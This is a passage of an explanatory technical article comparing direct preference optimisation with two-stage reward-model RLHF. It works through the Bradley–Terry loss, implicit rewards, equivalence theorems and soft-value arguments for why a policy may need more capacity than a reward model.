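# How Much Model Capacity Preference Data Requires: Direct Preference Optimisation Compared with Reward-Model Training

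## What is being fitted, and what does capacity mean?

Developers of chat assistants usually finish training a language model on comparisons. People, or another model in their place, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then shifts the language model towards answers of the marked kind. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF, the older method, trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO is simpler to run, and it spread quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron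 4 340B and two generations of Tülu among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

Several groups think DPO needs a larger model than reward-model training does, even though both methods use the same data, make the same statistical assumption and can start from the same transformer. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that a policy has a harder target to fit than a reward model of the same scale. But "capacity" and "fit" each have several meanings in this literature, and whether a claim holds can depend on which meaning is used.

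### One comparison

Each item in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). For example, the prompt might be "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and the two responses "Six minutes from the boil, then straight into cold water" and "Boil it until it is done." A rater marks the six-minute answer as better but gives no grade or reason.

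As a *policy*, a language model is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log probability is the sum of the token log probabilities. Both methods penalise the trained policy for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

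Learning from a bare label requires some assumption about how labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a scalar reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

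Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For one pair, that means making this loss small:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. If a model scores the six-minute answer 1.2 and the vague one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted chance of the observed label is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.17, and equal scores give $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss. The loss never reaches zero. It is still about 0.007 at a difference of 5, so training on this pair alone would keep widening the gap.

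No amount of capacity lets a Bradley–Terry model reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose a group of raters prefers answer A to B by two to one, B to C by two to one, and C to A by two to one. The model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that the Bradley–Terry assumption is unreasonable for data pooled across raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis. Shi and colleagues also adopt it, for simplicity.

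### Two scores from one transformer

So far $r$ could be any function that returns a number. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the two standard ways of getting that number from a language model. They split the model into a backbone, which turns a sequence of tokens into a hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$ (a vector of $D$ numbers), and an unembedding matrix, which converts $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability for every possible next token.

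To build an *explicit reward model*, one removes the unembedding matrix and puts a single trainable vector $\mathbf{u}$ in its place. The backbone reads the prompt and the entire response, and the score is a dot product with the final hidden state:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle.$$

For example, with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the new head has 4,096 parameters, while the unembedding matrix it replaces had about 524 million. The backbone, which normally stays trainable, contains almost all of the reward model's parameters.

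The *implicit reward* leaves the language model as it was and reads the score off its probabilities:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{k} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of trainable parameters, $y_k$ is the $k$th token of the response, $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The reference term is a fixed number for each response, so it adds no trainable parameters.

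Put each score into the same Bradley–Terry loss and the two training objectives are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward model}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y_w}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y_l}\rangle\big)\Big],\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big],
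\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference dataset. Only the score differs. Swamy and colleagues call a whole-response scorer "global" and a scorer that adds up token log-probabilities "local", and they describe DPO as, at heart, a classification problem over local reward models.

In the egg example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the six-minute answer a log-probability of −24 and the vague answer −15 (short, bland text is often more probable). After some training, the policy gives them −20 and −19. The implicit rewards are then $0.1 \times (-20 + 24) = 0.4$ and $0.1 \times (-19 + 15) = -0.4$. The difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, the same as for the explicit reward model. But to reach this loss, the policy had to make the six-minute answer $e^4 \approx 55$ times more probable and the vague answer 55 times less probable. An explicit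 reward model reaches the same loss without assigning a probability to either answer.

The vague answer, at −19, is still more probable than the good one, at −20, so the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by raw likelihood even though it ranks it correctly by implicit reward. A ranking accuracy for a DPO model therefore means little unless we know which score was used. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that DPO models' accuracy dropped significantly when the reference term was missing.

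### The stage that DPO leaves out

A trained reward model can score answers and cannot write them. Two-stage RLHF therefore goes on to train a policy against it, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the two policies on text that the trained policy produces. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy. Because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot simply differentiate through the sampling step, so this stage normally uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

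The classic reward-model pipeline takes more memory and computation than DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counts four models in memory at once for the pipeline and two for DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) adds that DPO avoids generating new responses during training, which is usually slow, and needs no value model (an extra network that PPO trains to estimate future reward).

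DPO can skip this stage because the objective above has a known solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Under suitable assumptions, a policy trained by DPO is therefore already the best policy for its own implicit reward.

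The number of stages matters for capacity because two-stage RLHF has two models whose sizes can differ. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models, which used a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. DPO trains only one model, so that model must have all the capacity needed to fit the comparisons.

### What people mean by capacity

The simplest measure of capacity is the number of trainable parameters. Shi and colleagues give the reward model and the policy separate counts, $d_R$ and $d_P$, and use such counts to bound how much data each method needs. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) treats the count as a rough guide to the capacity of a feed-forward network, but warns that some activation functions make capacity far larger than the count.

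Most of Shi and colleagues' theorems, however, depend mainly on the *model class*, the set of all functions that an architecture can express as its trainable parameters vary. A target is *realisable* if the class contains it, and otherwise the class is *misspecified*. The number of parameters does not determine which functions a class contains. For example, the functions $ax + b$ and the functions $ax^2 + b$ both have two parameters, but neither family contains the other. Since every policy defines an implicit reward, a class of policies also defines a class of reward functions, which may equal the explicit reward model's class, sit inside it, contain it, or only overlap with it. Swamy and colleagues train both kinds of scorer from the same checkpoint, with one extra linear layer for the explicit reward model, and regard this as a relatively faithful version of equal classes. This is a reasonable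 experimental control, but a shared backbone does not prove that the classes are equal.

Experimenters who want a smaller model class often keep the large model and restrict what training can change. Shi and colleagues weaken a reward model by freezing everything except the linear head and the last block of layers, and weaken a policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. Another common restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $\Delta W$ that is the product of two thin matrices of rank $r$. This cuts the trainable parameters of a $D \times D$ matrix from $D^2$ to $2Dr$ (*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, 2025). For $D = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the number falls from 16.8 million to 65,536. Changing the rank can have a modest effect on fit. *Feature Geometry of LoRA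 Adapters* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 10,000 instruction examples (not on preferences). Going from rank 4 to rank 32 raised the trainable share from 0.048% to 0.387% of the model and lowered the final training loss from 1.127 to 0.991.

Even the rank overstates how much capacity training uses. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, separates expressive capacity, the upper limit for a whole family of models, from effective complexity, which belongs to one trained model with its parameters fixed. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) measured something close to effective complexity for LoRA under reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, using an entropy-based count of the directions that a learned update occupies. At a nominal rank of 8 the count was about 59% of the rank, and at 256 it was about 7%, or 18 directions. The count did not predict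 success, since the rank-256 run collapsed while a rank-64 run with about 14 directions still worked. A sweep over adapter ranks therefore varies the upper limit on capacity, and the capacity used has to be measured separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports an information-theoretic argument that reinforcement learning updates may need little effective capacity. If so, the second stage of RLHF may require a large pretrained policy but only a small trainable change to it.

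Circuit depth describes the target function rather than the model. If a function is written as a network of simple gates, its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, a tree of two-input gates needs ten levels to test whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. Swamy and colleagues define a reward as "simpler" than the best policy for it if a shallower circuit can compute the reward. They also note that large networks trained by gradient descent often find simple functions without needing more examples. A simple target could therefore be easier to learn even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters and equal model classes, and comparing parameter counts would not reveal this.

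### Fitting the pairs, representing the target, ranking new pairs

Success on preference data is similarly ambiguous. The weakest test is whether the model fits the training pairs. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) counts a pair as learned when its *reward margin*, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, is above zero. A dataset of $N$ comparisons then amounts to $N$ inequalities. A large enough model can satisfy them all by memorising particular responses, provided the labels are consistent, meaning that no pair is labelled both ways and no preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). If a model fails to fit consistent labels, either the model class is too small or the optimiser did not find a solution. Fitting the training pairs shows little about the raters or about how the model will do on new prompts.

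Accuracy in ranking unseen pairs is the usual measure of generalisation. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The result depends on whether the held-out pairs resemble the training data or contain new kinds of prompt or responses from a different model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit and explicit reward models fitted their training data about equally well, but the implicit ones ranked less accurately when the pairs differed from the training data in these ways. Ranking accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from fit.

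Whether a class can represent the true target is harder to observe, because this depends on the best member of the class, not the one that training found. The answer can also differ between the reward class and the policy class. The reward class can represent its target if it contains the true reward $r^\star$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and the policy class can if it contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r^\star/\beta)$.

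Both are stricter than ranking, because they depend on the sizes of reward differences as well as their signs. If 70% of raters prefer the six-minute answer, the true difference in reward is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, but a single label in the training set pushes the fitted difference towards infinity. Ranking accuracy is the same whether the fitted difference is 0.01, 0.85 or 8.5. A reward model that doubles every true reward ranks every pair correctly and scores perfectly on any benchmark whose labels follow the true reward. However, it predicts an 84% preference where the raters split 70 to 30, and its optimal policy is the one the true reward would give at half the intended $\beta$, which is further from the reference than intended.

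## Are the two methods equivalent when capacity is unlimited?

With unlimited capacity, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same best policy. Capacity is unlimited when the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, chosen separately for each prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this policy class tabular, because one could store each policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. The derivation of DPO assumes a tabular policy, but no real language model is tabular.

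### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. With the KL penalty written out, the RLHF objective for this prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta\big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big) \Big].$$

To find the best $\pi$, Rafailov and colleagues define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

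The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substitute this into $J$, and the reference policy drops out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

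The formula for $r$ expresses a reward in terms of its own best policy. Its first term is the implicit reward, and its second term depends only on the prompt. For real text nobody can compute that second term exactly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about $10^{255}$ responses of 50 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels:

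$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right].$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss. The constant also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several answers. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often miss the implication that DPO is still learning a reward model, with the reward stored in the form of the policy.

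### An example with three responses

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| True reward | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Optimal policy | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 1 |
| Implicit reward | −0.642 | 0.051 | 0.744 | |

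Here $Z = 1.9$, and dividing the third row by 1.9 gives the optimal policy, which scores $\ln 1.9 \approx 0.642$ under the objective. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would score 0.485. Always answering C would earn the highest reward but score −0.223, because its KL penalty is $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$.

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus $\ln 1.9$, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. The predicted preferences are therefore unchanged too, with raters choosing B over A two times in three and C over A four times in five.

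The shift has to be $-\ln 1.9$ because implicit rewards must satisfy a constraint. For any policy with implicit reward $\hat r$,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = 1,$$

since the terms of this sum are the policy's own probabilities. The true rewards in the table give 1.9, so no policy has exactly those numbers as its implicit rewards. An explicit reward model can choose three numbers freely here, while a policy over three responses can choose only two. But comparisons between three responses also determine only two numbers, since the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The constraint removes only the overall level of the rewards, which no comparison could have revealed.

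Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. If the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of a policy.

The constraint would matter if raters compared answers to different prompts or gave absolute grades, because the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms would no longer cancel. An explicit reward model could learn to give every answer to a prompt a negative reward, but an implicit reward cannot be negative for every answer, because the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is always one.

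*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the equivalence even in this setting. It argues that the derivation assumes the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which need not be true. Suppose B's reward were $\ln 1.5$ instead of $\ln 2$. Raters would prefer B 60% of the time, but the optimal policy would still favour A, by 0.5 to 0.45 before normalising. The paper concludes that in such cases the two methods optimise different objectives.

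This conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula linking reward to policy holds whichever response is more probable. If raters prefer B to A by 60 to 40, the DPO loss on this pair is lowest when the policy's odds of B against A are 1.5 times the reference policy's, and the RLHF optimum has the same odds. It does follow that both methods share a weakness, because the optimal policy favours a worse answer if the reference policy favours it strongly enough.

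### Matching classes and finite data

So far the policy class has contained every policy. Swamy and colleagues prove equivalence results for smaller classes and for any preference dataset, however small or narrow in coverage. Their central assumption is that the reward class and the policy class match. This means that the reward class $\mathcal{R}$ equals $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, the set of scores $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class $\Pi$.

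The first theorem leaves out the reference policy and compares RLHF with plain maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood fits a policy directly, using $\log \pi$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. RLHF fits a reward model from $\mathcal{R}$, then looks for the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest expected reward plus entropy. The entropy term replaces the KL penalty and favours policies that spread probability over many responses. The theorem is that both methods have the same solutions.

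Both methods begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is $\log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximum likelihood finds. The best policy for a reward $r$ under the entropy bonus is proportional to $e^{r}$. For $r = \log \hat\pi$, this is $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, which belongs to $\Pi$. The reinforcement learning stage therefore only recovers the policy that direct fitting finds in one step.

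The second theorem includes the reference policy again and shows that RLHF and DPO share solutions. It also assumes realisability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the policies that fit the comparisons best out of all possible policies. This assumption is needed because DPO scores a response by $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the reward class in the theorem contains $\log \pi$. Converting one into the other means multiplying a policy by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and renormalising, and a restricted class may not contain the result.

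Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption by matching the reward class, up to constant shifts, to the implicit rewards $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that DPO uses as scores. They show that the two methods then perform equally well with unlimited data and exact optimisation, even if neither class contains its target.

These theorems do not guarantee that two training runs end at the same policy. Swamy and colleagues state the results for sets of solutions in a later version of their paper, and such a set can be large. Suppose the dataset for the three-response prompt compares only A with B, and raters choose B two times in three. Any policy that makes B 1.2 times as probable as A fits perfectly. The policy in the table does, with C at 42%, and so does (0.45, 0.54, 0.01), with C at 1%. Each is a solution for DPO, and for RLHF under some best-fitting reward model. The data do not determine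 C's probability, so it depends on the training procedure.

### Which assumptions hold in practice?

The theorems assume exact optimisation, and this assumption fails. They require the best possible fit to the comparisons and, for RLHF, also the best possible policy for the fitted reward. When each pair has one label and the labels are consistent, a flexible model has no finite best fit, so the result depends on when training stops.

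The reinforcement learning stage can also fail to reach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In one condition they gave PPO the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the result. Exact optimisation would have given PPO the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence, so PPO had not found the optimum.

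The classes differ when the reward model is far smaller than the policy, and they can differ even when both models start from the same checkpoint.

Realisability is the least plausible assumption. In the later version of the second theorem, $\Pi$ must contain every policy that achieves the best possible fit. A finite dataset does not constrain behaviour on prompts it leaves out, so these policies include every possible behaviour on those prompts. Only a class that is close to tabular could contain them all. The alternative is to assume that the class can represent the true reward, meaning that some policy in it has the true reward as its implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO with unlimited data then finds that policy, which is also the RLHF solution. They expect this assumption to fail for real language models, which have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt–response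 pairs. When it fails, the DPO solution can depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

Two other assumptions cause fewer problems. The Bradley–Terry model may describe raters badly, but both methods use it, so any resulting error is the same when their model classes match. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the reference policy gives every response a positive probability too.

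### Can a reward model add information?

A separate argument from information theory also suggests that training a reward model first should not help. By the data-processing inequality, if $Z$ is a function of $Y$ alone, then $Z$ contains no more information about a third quantity $X$ than $Y$ does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, explains the theorem as meaning that no amount of processing is a substitute for sufficient data.

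Swamy and colleagues apply this to preference training. Let $X$ be what the raters prefer and $Y$ the preference dataset. The reward model is a function of the dataset and the base model it starts from, and DPO also uses both. For example, 1,000 binary labels contain at most 1,000 bits of information about the raters. A reward model trained on them can label a million new responses, but those million labels contain at most 1,000 bits about the raters beyond what was in the base model. Sampling from the policy during reinforcement learning adds no information about the raters either, because the reward model scores the samples and no human sees them.

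The argument assumes that both methods start from the same information. It does not apply if the reward model starts from a stronger base model, if it trains on extra comparisons, or if human raters judge the new samples instead. The argument also does not show that using a reward model must make the final policy worse. The equivalence theorems imply that it does not when the policy and reward classes match and optimisation is exact.

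Data can also contain information that a learner lacks the computing power to use. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in Claude Shannon's standard theory, someone who knows the number gains no information from being told that it is 89 × 97. But the answer saves them work, and for a number hundreds of digits long it could save more work than any computer can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that accounts for the observer's modelling power and computing limits. Under their measure, computation can create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for Shannon's measure. They do not study preference training, but a reward model might similarly turn the comparisons into a form that a finite policy can learn from more easily, without adding any facts about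 the raters.

### Why matching classes may not be equally easy to learn

The equivalence theorems compare the best solutions in each class, not how hard those solutions are to find. Swamy and colleagues point out that even when rewards and policies correspond one to one, a reward and its policy can differ greatly in complexity. In the three-response example, computing a reward from the policy takes one division and one logarithm, but computing the policy from the rewards requires the sum $Z$ over all the responses. This sum is trivial to compute for three responses and impossible to compute directly for $10^{255}$.

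For a tabular model the difference doesn't matter, since a table can store the policy's probabilities as easily as the rewards. A transformer must compute its probabilities with a fixed number of layers, and gradient descent must find suitable weights from a limited number of comparisons. If the policy is more complicated than the reward function, DPO may need more data or a larger network to learn it, even though a matching reward class contains an equivalent solution. Swamy and colleagues found that policies trained online with a reward model's labels beat policies trained by offline DPO, even when the policy and reward classes were closely matched.

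## Why does a policy have a more complicated target than a reward model?

A reward model scores an answer after reading all of it. A policy writes the answer one token at a time, and must give each token a probability before the later tokens exist. The right probability depends on which finished answers could follow, how good they are and how likely the model is to write them. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy therefore has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size, and that DPO needs more comparisons as a result. They support this with an exact formula that holds for any model that generates text token by token, and with a theorem about a two-token task that relies on much narrower assumptions.

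### The value of an unfinished answer

For whole responses, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r^\star/\beta)$ and rescales. A language model outputs only next-token probabilities, so it needs a version of this rule for single tokens:

$$\pi^\star(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\, \exp\!\big(q^\star(y_{\le k})/\beta\big).$$

Here $y_{\le k}$ is the response up to and including its $k$th token, and $q^\star(y_{\le k})$ is the *soft value* of having written that much. (It also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.) A recursion defines it:

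$$
q^\star(y_{\le k}) =
\begin{cases}
r^\star(x, y) & \text{if } y_k \text{ ends the response},\\[4pt]
\beta \log \displaystyle\sum_{s} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, y_{\le k})\, \exp\!\big(q^\star(y_{\le k}, s)/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise},
\end{cases}
$$

where $s$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The value of a finished response is its reward. The value of an unfinished response is an average over all the ways to extend it by one token, weighted by how often the reference policy would choose each. Computing it means working backwards from the end.

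Shi and colleagues attribute this description of the optimal policy to *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. The title refers to the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which gives the expected future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Shi and colleagues rewrite the formula so that $q^\star$ and the reference policy are separate factors.

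Applying the recursion repeatedly, until every response is finished, gives

$$q^\star(y_{\le k}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r^\star(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

where the average is over complete responses that begin with $y_{\le k}$ and continue as the reference policy would. After the first token of a 50-token response, with a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{250}$ such continuations.

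The average is "soft" because $\beta$ determines how much the best continuations count. Suppose an unfinished response leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its ordinary average reward is 0.1. Its soft value is 0.105 when $\beta = 10$, 0.159 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.770 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference, so a good continuation adds a lot to the soft value even if the reference rarely produces it.

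The recursion also determines how a policy must divide its implicit reward among tokens. At the optimum,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})} = q^\star(y_{\le k}) - q^\star(y_{<k}),$$

so each token's share is the change in soft value that it brings. The value before any token is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Adding up the shares cancels every intermediate value and leaves $r^\star(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, the same implicit reward for the whole response as before. An explicit reward model only has to get this total right, up to a constant for each prompt. A policy also has to get every share right, because its next-token probabilities must sum to one at each step.

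### Two tokens and two reference policies

Suppose the vocabulary is {A, B}, every response has two tokens, and $\beta = 1$. AB has a reward of 1, and the other three responses have a reward of 0. A reward model only needs to check whether the response is AB.

The best policy also depends on the reference policy. The table compares two reference policies that differ only in how they choose the second token after A. One chooses A or B with equal probability, while the other chooses B only one time in ten. Both choose A or B with equal probability for the first token and for the second token after B.

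| | Reference writes B after A with probability 0.5 | Reference writes B after A with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of AB | 1 | 1 |
| Soft value of A as the first token | 0.620 | 0.159 |
| Soft value of B as the first token | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal probability of A as the first token | 0.650 | 0.540 |
| Optimal probability of B after A | 0.731 | 0.232 |
| Implicit reward of the first token, A | 0.263 | 0.076 |
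| Implicit reward of the second token, B | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Implicit reward of AB | 0.643 | 0.918 |
| Implicit reward of each other response | −0.357 | −0.082 |

With the fair coin, the soft value of A is $\ln(0.5 + 0.5e) \approx 0.620$. The optimal first-token probabilities are in the ratio $e^{0.620}$ to $e^0$, or 1.859 to 1, which gives A a probability of 0.65. With the other reference, starting with A is less useful because B rarely follows, so the soft value of A is only $\ln(0.9 + 0.1e) \approx 0.159$ and its probability is 0.54.

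The reward is the same in both columns, and so are the preferences it predicts. The implicit reward of AB exceeds that of every other response by exactly 1, so the same reward model would be correct for both references. The policy, however, needs different probabilities for each reference at both steps.

In DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so it already has the correct probability that B follows A. But it still has to learn how that probability should affect its choice of first token. Before writing A, the network must in effect compute how likely B is to follow and how much reward AB would receive.

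The egg question from earlier has the same structure. Two reference policies could be equally likely to begin an answer with "Six", but one usually continues with "minutes from the boil" and the other usually continues with "eggs need a large pan". A rater who likes the six-minute answer gives the same label in both cases, but the optimal policy makes "Six" more probable with the first reference than with the second.

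### When is the target really harder?

A policy's target is sometimes no more complex than a reward model's, although Shi and colleagues write that it is always more complex. Suppose the reward is the number of Bs in the response, and the reference policy chooses each token with a fair coin toss. The soft value of the remaining tokens then doesn't depend on what the policy has written so far, so it drops out. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes B with probability 0.731 at every position, which is no harder to represent than counting Bs.

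The policy's target becomes harder when an early token changes which tokens are likely to come later or how much they are worth. Both happen constantly in natural text. For example, the first line of a proof affects which proofs can follow and whether the model can finish them. The claim is therefore plausible for language models in general, but the recursion alone isn't enough to work out how much harder the target is for a particular network.

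The final policy in two-stage RLHF should also be $\pi^\star$, and a network that cannot represent $\pi^\star$ cannot reach it by either method. But DPO has to learn both the reward and its consequences for every early token from the labelled pairs. RLHF uses the labelled pairs only to learn the reward, then learns the consequences by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Sampling takes computation but no further human labels, so RLHF can use many more samples than labelled pairs.

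Shi and colleagues acknowledge that learning the harder target, $q^\star$, can provide information about which steps of a response helped, which a single score for the whole response does not give. But they object to the number of comparisons needed to learn $q^\star$ from preferences.

### How a simple reward becomes a complicated policy

Shi and colleagues measure this effect with models that are linear in a fixed set of features. A feature is a number computed from the text, and $\psi(y)$ is the vector of all $d$ features of a response $y$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on these features.

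If the model chooses the whole response in one step, the policy's target is no harder than the reward. Theorists call this setting a linear bandit. The reward model and the policy are

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta\, \theta^\top \psi(y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \psi(y)\big).$$

The policy's implicit reward is $\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y)$ minus a constant, and the constant cancels when DPO compares two responses. Both methods therefore fit the same logistic regression, with the same best weights $\theta^\star$, and need the same number of comparisons.

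With two steps, the policy's target becomes more complicated than the reward model's. Shi and colleagues give each position its own weights and its own features, which may depend on all the text so far. The best weights for the reward model are still the true reward weights, but the best policy weights for an early token must capture the reward weights plus the soft value of what comes next. Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function".

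Their example is a task in which the model writes a token $a$ and then a token $b$, with true reward

$$r^\star(a,b) = \beta\, w_{\text{sparse}}^\top \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi(a,b)_1.$$

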